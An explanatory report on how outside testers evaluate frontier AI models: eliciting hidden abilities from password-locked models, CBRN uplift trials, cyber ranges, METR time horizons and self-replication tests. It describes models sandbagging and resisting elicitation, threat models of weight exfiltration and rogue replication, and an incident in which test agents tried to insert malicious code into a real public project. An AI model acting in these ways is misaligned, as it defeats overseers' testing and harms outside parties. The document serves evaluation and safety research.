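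Testers can separate these causes by running the same tasks on several versions of the system. If scores rise when the developer turns off the filters, the filters were hiding some of the model's ability. If scores rise again with a helpful-only model, refusal training was hiding more. For individual failures, Charnock and colleagues recommend reading the raw chain of thought, which can show whether the model got stuck or declined to help. All of these checks depend on what the developer agrees to provide. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 is offered to a few trusted partners with relevant safeguards lifted.

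### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

A helpful-only model can perform below its ability even when it refuses nothing. It might have learned to give poor answers to certain kinds of prompt, or it might underperform deliberately because it recognises a test. Fine-tuning on good answers may bring the ability out, but to check this, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know.

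Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by "password-locking" them. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

Fine-tuning worked well when the researchers had good examples. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example often restored most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries less information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even those with different passwords. But training on answers from a weak model left much of the ability hidden, no matter how many answers the researchers used.

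They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score the model's answers but no example answers. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding, but did poorly in mathematics when the locked model almost never produced a correct solution that training could reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) later trained models to avoid trying the useful actions, and these models resisted this kind of elicitation.

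Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make their models resist clever prompts, and they describe the models as poorly suited to testing prompting methods. Their results therefore show that fine-tuning can work, but not that prompting would have failed.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared ways of recovering a model's hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), it found that fine-tuning succeeded where additive activation steering failed. Additive steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations as it runs. Le and colleagues think it often fails because a locked model's performance stays low until its activations pass a threshold. Their method uses a few pairs of examples to find the relevant direction in the activations, then moves the activations along it to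 the level of an honest reference. Across 11 locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance. The method needs no training, but it does require access to the model's internals.

Taylor and colleagues compared prompting and training more directly in an auditing exercise. One team prepared five models, two of them password-locked, and another team had to find the locked ones. In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours and could use prompts, transcripts and some readings of the models' internals, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly. A locked model called Cedar responded less to the prompts than some ordinary models.

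The passwords help explain why prompting fell short. Cedar's was a string of special tokens that people do not normally type. The other locked model, Oak, showed its hacking ability when its tool descriptions were indented by two spaces, but not when they had the usual four. Someone with an endpoint could have sent Oak the right prompt, but would have had little reason to think of it.

In the second phase, the team could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task brought Cedar's performance above the level its password unlocked. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but it worked when the researchers tried it afterwards. Even with fine-tuning, the team classified only two models correctly, partly because training on one example sometimes improved ordinary models too. One ordinary model gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions.

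An improvement after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model was hiding an ability, because training can also teach new ones. Oak gained 35 points on the hacking tasks from one demonstration, although its password had unlocked only 13 points. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for distinguishing bringing out an existing ability from teaching a new one, but its examples are toy models.

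Prompting worked well in *GEPA*, where the models had not been trained to underperform and the program could learn from scored attempts. It worked badly in the auditing exercise, where training had tied the ability to a trigger the testers did not know. Outside testers often cannot tell which situation applies to a new model. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on the tasks in a test to remove any hidden underperformance. Outside testers would need a fine-tuning API to do the same with a closed model.

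## How is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons assessed?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, testers mainly want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources alone. A model that only repeats a textbook gives little uplift, because people can read the textbook without it.

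Developers compare the results with thresholds in their safety policies. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Developers can also change these thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to CB-2.

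Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they collect indirect evidence. Putting written questions to a new model takes the least work. Long written tasks, agent tasks with laboratory software and trials with human participants usually take more work but come closer to real use. Testers need only an endpoint for all of these methods, ideally for a helpful-only model with the filters off.

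### Questions written by experts

Early public question sets, such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) of 2024, were multiple-choice tests with four options, so random guessing scored about 25%. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) of 2025 is much harder. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and left out explicitly hazardous material.

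*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the format, in which each question comes with four to ten statements and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Someone who flipped a coin for each of n statements would get the question right with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about 6% for four statements and 0.1% for ten.

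Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, could use anything except language models and colleagues, and scored 22.2% on average. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities.

Developers can no longer cite VCT results as evidence that a model is not dangerous, as they could when models scored below experts. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous either, because virologists who miss nearly four in five of the questions still run successful experiments. In a laboratory they have more time and can ask a colleague.

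Developers still use the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes it among the CB-1 evaluations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places the Beam model among the best performers, but only on the 107 questions that do not require images, where experts scored 21.1%. Beam's result is not comparable with scores on the full test.

### Long written tasks

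Testers use long design or planning tasks to find out whether a model can carry a plan through many connected steps, which a question set cannot show. The tasks take hours, and testers score the results against a marking scheme.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers long virology tasks, an uplift trial and experts' attempts to elicit dangerous help. In the trial, PhD-level participants who had the model scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-reconstruction task as those who had only the internet. Anthropic later ran a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists for Claude Mythos Preview, in which plans made with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for plans made without one. The graders considered none of the plans fully viable, however, so a much higher average score does not mean that any plan would work.

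A task's design can also hide uplift. Zhang and colleagues gave novices a difficult virology design task, and those with language models scored slightly lower (53.4%) than those without (58.2%). Everyone had received the published paper that described the underlying method, so the models could not help by finding it. The researchers had also accidentally left a section out of the instructions.

### Agents that use laboratory software

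Much modern biology happens on a computer, where an agent can do the work itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that use biological software and laboratory automation, such as writing a program for a robot that handles liquids. It compared eight leading models with 175 hours of work by human experts, and the agents matched or beat the experts. The study also carried out one of the tasks in a real laboratory to check that success on the computer carried over.

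In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, tested how well seven models could choose and run specialised software for designing and analysing proteins. Many scored around 80% when asked to name a suitable program for a stated function. All did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out which function it needed. Agents could often run the software, but most could not do so reliably, and they frequently failed because they mishandled data. Adding more biological detail to the prompt did not consistently help.

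Closed models often refused these tasks, or a filter blocked them, especially when the questions involved viruses, so their scores partly measured their safeguards.

### Trials with people

The most direct test of uplift is to compare people who are given a model with people who have only the internet. Zhang and colleagues did this with eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between the two conditions. Another 47, who could program, typically did one coding or agent task each, with or without language models. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

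Access to the models raised accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as a 4.16-fold improvement (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while the experts scored 22.2%. On one *ABC-Bench* task, the scores were 77.8% with models and 16.7% without.

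The models alone usually beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were not using some of the available help. They also had trouble judging that help, averaging only about 45% when they said they were 100% confident.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in a laboratory. Their organisation, the nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no human guidance.

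The work modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, ending with a virus engineered to carry a fluorescent marker. Three core tasks counted towards the main result: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them. The researchers registered the design in advance and counted dropouts as failures.

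| Outcome | With language models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 | −1.4 points |
| Growing cells | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 | +14 points |

The models did not increase completion of the core tasks. They may have helped with growing cells, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Participants with models were also further along at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

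### From a trial result to a threshold

The calculation for the main result is short:

ratio = (4/77) ÷ (5/76) = 0.79

difference = 4/77 − 5/76 = −1.4 percentage points

With only nine successes in total, both numbers are very uncertain. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio. The true effect could have been a cut of three-quarters in the success rate or a rise to more than double. For the difference, the usual approximation for the standard error is

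√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p is the success rate in each group and n is the number of people. This gives 3.8 points, and an interval from about −9 to +6 points. The approximation is rough when successes are so rare.

Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the group with models would have needed at least 13 successes, or 17%, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level on the trial's one-sided test. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and 150 participants would have been more than enough to detect that difference. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

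After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, though there may be none.

Whether such a result crosses a developer's threshold depends on whether the developer requires proof that the model gives meaningful help or proof that it does not. CB-1, as Anthropic summarises it, refers to meaningful help but gives no number. Suppose a developer decided that doubling a novice's chance of success would count as meaningful help. This trial neither proves a doubling, because the lower end of the interval is 0.24, nor rules one out, because the upper end is 2.62. A developer that added safeguards only after a trial had proved a doubling would therefore not add them, while one that had to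 rule out a doubling before releasing a model without safeguards could not release it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies followed the second approach in 2025, adding safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

A fivefold effect would have been much easier to see, and the interval excludes it for the models of mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, what an effect of that size would mean. The forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without. They therefore expected a fivefold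 gain in laboratory success to only about double the risk.

### Do written tests predict success at the bench?

Both trials used models from about the same period, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. Novices with models beat experts on several of the computer-based tests, but in the laboratory, novices with models completed the core tasks no more often than people without them. The trials had different participants and tasks, so their results are not directly comparable, but they are the best public evidence that written tests overstate how much a model helps a beginner.

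Before the results came out, most forecasters expected a large effect. The median prediction was that 27% of the language-model group would finish the core tasks. Virologists, who know the work best, were the furthest off, with a median of 40%.

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% never uploaded an image for analysis, but those who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells.

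The second explanation is tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic techniques, such as measuring liquids and keeping samples sterile, within days under supervision or weeks alone, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a teacher.

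The trial's records also weaken the case that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task, whose first step, choosing the right pieces from a collection, can be worked out entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the language-model group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right ones, but many had also asked for wrong pieces and then used them. Only 29 ended up with a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

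That puts the success rate for the hands-on part at up to 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had started from a workable choice. The higher figure may overstate how well beginners in general would do, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Rodriguez and his co-authors work at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff helped to create the VCT, so they have some stake in the value of written tests. But their argument is based on the trial's notebooks, and Hong and colleagues also report that models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials.

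The trial therefore shows that a high overall score on written tests did not translate into success for beginners in 2025, but not that better answers would have been useless to them. A written test of the step where participants went wrong might have predicted the failure. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, which is closer to such a test, in November 2026. Its 100 tasks require agents to interpret raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and failed experiments that tidy exam questions leave out.

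Repeating the trial with current models would be the best way to settle how much has changed. Forecasters who had seen the first results expected only 7% of the language-model group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, but the reanalysis suggests there is room for a larger rise. There is little other laboratory evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which only about ten employees, none with laboratory experience, tried to make bacteria produce a marker molecule. These trials also provide little evidence about CB-2, which concerns expert work. A trial of expert work would be harder to run than one that tests beginners on known methods, because it would require recruiting teams of experts and defining success at something new.

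Time is a bigger obstacle to these trials than cost. An account by a member of the trial team, published by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology question set. But four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The METR account proposes running trials about twice a year to check the written tests that companies use for each release. This approach works best for models behind an endpoint, where a developer can still tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem.

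### Why most public evidence concerns biology

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has about ten pages of biological test results, while its sections on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks together fit on a single page.

Secrecy explains much of the gap for nuclear weapons. United States law treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified as soon as anyone produces it, so a realistic set of questions and correct answers would be classified too. Outside researchers cannot write such a test, and a company cannot publish it. Anthropic has instead worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, whose staff have the clearances to judge a model's answers. The testing is still done by querying the model, but the public learns little beyond the conclusion.

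The type of weapon also matters. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to obtain even with a chatbot's help, so information is a smaller part of the problem. In biology, knowledge and skill are a larger part, and an infectious agent could spread far beyond the place of release. Biologists can also test the relevant skills on harmless organisms, as the Active Site trial did. Chemistry falls between the two. Researchers could in principle run similar trials with harmless compounds, but detailed questions about chemical weapons can come close to instructions for making them.

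### Reporting the tests

Even where testers can publish, readers often get too little detail to judge the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to assess published reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used it to assess three model reports that predated the standard.

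To interpret a model's percentage score on the VCT, a reader needs to know whether the model was given all 279 questions or only the 107 without images, whether the testers scored refusals as wrong answers, and how long the experts in the comparison had to work. An outside tester with an endpoint could check by rerunning a public question set, but many of the most sensitive questions are private, so the developer's report may be the only evidence available.

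The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks but not trials with people. For those trials, researchers can use reporting standards from medicine, as Hong and colleagues did by following CONSORT, the reporting guidelines for randomised trials.

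## How can an endpoint reveal cyber and autonomous capabilities?

Tests of hacking and autonomy can come closer to the real activity than biosecurity tests can, because the activity happens on a computer. A tester can build a network for the model to break into, or give it an unfinished research project, and then check how far it got. Biosecurity testers cannot let a model do the dangerous work itself, so they rely on written questions and harmless substitutes.

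Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks without human help. METR looks in particular for the ability to automate AI research and development (R&D), which could bring more capable models sooner, and for "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running outside human control.

### How a model that only returns text can act

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can repair a program that crashes. The test runs as follows:

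1. The scaffold starts an isolated computer called a sandbox and copies the broken program onto it.
2. The scaffold sends the endpoint a description of the task and the available tools, such as one for running commands.
3. The model returns text that includes a command, perhaps one that lists the program's files.
4. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox, adds the result to the record of the run and sends the whole record back to the endpoint.
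5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a limit on tokens, time or money.
6. A scoring program runs the repaired program and records whether it still crashes.

The tester controls everything here except the model, so inference alone is enough.

Long runs use a lot of tokens because the scaffold resends the record at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the record is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has processed about 5 million tokens in total (1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100)).

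Many evaluators run these tests with Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. An Inspect task consists mainly of a dataset of problems, a solver that manages the exchange with the model, and a scorer. Inspect can set up the sandbox, enforce limits and save a log of each run. The tester selects a model by name, so the same task can run on a closed model through its developer's API or on an open-weight model on the tester's own machines.

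When METR switched from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, it checked whether the framework affects results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and the other three showed no significant difference. METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a full evaluation, in which staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set, about 1,000 runs in total. In theory this takes a day, but software faults, broken tasks and checks for cheating extend it to at least one or two weeks. Even for open-weight models, METR looks for a hosting company with a reliable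 endpoint, and the company must agree not to keep the data, because many of the tasks are private.

The sandbox must also keep the agent away from real systems. In July 2026, AISI tested agents on simulated networks with open internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in 10 of the 122 runs acted against real people or organisations, including by trying to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no resulting harm. Some task prompts had wrongly suggested to the agent that the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run.

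### Hacking puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks

In a capture-the-flag problem, the tester hides a string of characters, the "flag", in a deliberately flawed system, and the model must exploit the flaw to read the string. The scorer only has to compare the model's answer with the flag.

The best models can solve nearly all the problems in the older public test sets. Cybench, from 2024, has 40 problems from four hacking competitions. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of them, given 30 attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol's high score in the second round of tests by Kassianik and colleagues is further evidence of this.

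AISI has its own suite of 95 short tasks at four difficulty levels. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates on expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The top two scores are too close to rank those models with confidence. Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level tasks in an earlier AISI evaluation, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

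Capture-the-flag problems are artificial, so other benchmarks use known flaws in real software. CyberGym, from 2025, contains 1,507 of them from 188 open-source projects. The model receives the unrepaired code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. The input counts as a success if it crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one. The best agent at first solved about 12%, while Anthropic reported 66% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Some of that score could come from memory, because the flaws and their repairs were public before the newer models finished training.

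Neither kind of test shows whether a model can link many steps into a complete attack. AISI therefore built two simulated networks, or cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network and requires a 32-step attack, while "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system and requires seven steps. The agent starts with a foothold in the network and must plan the rest of the attack itself.

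The UK AI Security Institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate range, and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run by any model reached step 22. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the tester.

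Later models completed both ranges, as the table shows. The results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and the earlier evaluations that Computing and Digital Watch covered. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Cooling Tower (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts (average of 22 steps) | Not completed |
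| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in the May report | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts can be enough to show that a model can complete a range, but they give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%, and three in ten with 7% to 65%. The later version of Mythos Preview was probably better than the first, but these counts do not prove it. The results also show that a new version of the same model can pass a test that earlier ones failed, so a result applies only to the version that the endpoint was running.

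### How METR measures a time horizon

Pass rates on different benchmarks are hard to compare because the tasks differ in difficulty. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks. These professionals have about five years of experience on average and usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For example, if two people succeeded, one in two hours and the other in eight, the task would count as four hours long.

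METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0% and 100%, to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[β × log₂(t / h)])

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

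Take a model with a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than 60 minutes, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8 and solve for t:

exp[0.6 × log₂(t / 60)] = 0.25

log₂(t / 60) = −2.31

t ≈ 12 minutes

A model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would therefore be reliable, in this looser sense, only on tasks of up to 12 minutes. By the same calculation, its 99% horizon would be about 18 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many very short tasks.

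A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR, which put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, looked at the model's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

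### Current estimates and the shortage of long tasks

The table gives some of METR's estimates. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, before it corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article on METR's November update.

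| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
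| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Not given in the article |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR had few tasks that the model could not do. To locate the point where a model starts to fail, testers need tasks on both sides of it. METR's January suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 were eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on five of those, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that no task was longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

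METR added much longer tasks in its November update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, according to Faisal. Paying experts to spend weeks on each of many tasks would be slow and expensive.

METR's estimates of how fast the time horizon is growing depend on the period measured. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Faisal reports 3.6 months, or about 110 days, from the November update. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be around 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon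 of a working week is close to 40 hours.

AISI applies the same method to its short hacking tasks but uses an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. The revised estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

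AISI has also run short of hard tasks. Only six in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as consistently once AISI removed the token limit. AISI keeps the limit even though it makes models look weaker, because without it the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

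### Can a model copy itself?

Letting a model spread across the internet to test replication would be unsafe, so evaluators divide the process into parts and test each one in a controlled setting. AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, covers four abilities: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a protected system, setting up the copy on new computers, and keeping it running there. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. Some tasks require an agent to take weights from a simulated server, but these weights can be stand-ins, so the tester needs only an endpoint for the model under test.

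Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models that AISI tested. It had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and it reached that level in nine families on the hardest versions of the tasks. If attempts are independent, a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt is enough to reach 50%.

The models could rent computers from cloud companies and take weights from systems with simple protections. They struggled to pass some companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would run reliably. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. In December 2025, it reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

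A model that passes each part separately may still fail to complete the whole process. If it had an 80% chance of passing each of the four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four about 41% of the time. But a real agent could retry a failed stage or get help from a person, so its success rate could be higher.

Evaluators can also use a model's general ability to judge whether it is likely to be dangerous. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. This fitted the existing trend, and METR judged the model unlikely to pose risks through replication or automated AI research. This reasoning is much weaker for a model with a horizon of a week, so newer models need more direct tests.

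### Testing the ability to do AI research

AI research is convenient to test in a sandbox because much of it consists of writing code and running experiments. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, compares AI agents with 61 human experts on seven open-ended tasks, such as making a training program run faster. With two hours per attempt, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and about twice as high with 32 hours in total. The agents used 2024 models, so these results no longer describe the best systems, but they show that whether agents or people score higher can depend on the time limit.

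OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Another model grades their work against more than 8,000 small requirements. The best agent in the original study, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%.

Research also requires judgement about which experiments are worth doing, and a scoring program cannot easily check this. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own staff assess them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly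 below it. METR used only a few such tasks, so the rate of improvement is hard to predict.

Researchers can also measure how much a model helps a person. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This figure comes from a single task and does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

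An endpoint cannot show how much AI speeds up research inside a company, because that also depends on how staff use it and what else slows them down. METR used internal information from Anthropic for a separate study in November 2026. The published version is heavily redacted, but Newsroom America reports that METR concluded AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company.

### Do the results carry over to real work?

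METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because the instructions are complete, nobody else is involved and a program can usually check the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result.

The investor Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that this makes forecasts based on METR's chart far too high. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. According to Faisal's summary, models had an 80% chance of success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

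Part of this gap may come from how the comparison was made. Naam estimated the models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, rather than using horizons METR had measured. METR also times people who are new to a project, and says its two-hour tasks represent two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. An employee who knows the project would finish the same task faster, so the task would count as shorter on a company's scale.

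These differences are unlikely to explain all of a 33-fold gap. OpenAI has also said that its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

High scores on checkable tasks are stronger evidence that a model can carry out cyberattacks than that it can fully automate AI research. An attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked, so checkable tasks imitate much hacking reasonably well. But a researcher may not know for months whether a research direction was a good choice.

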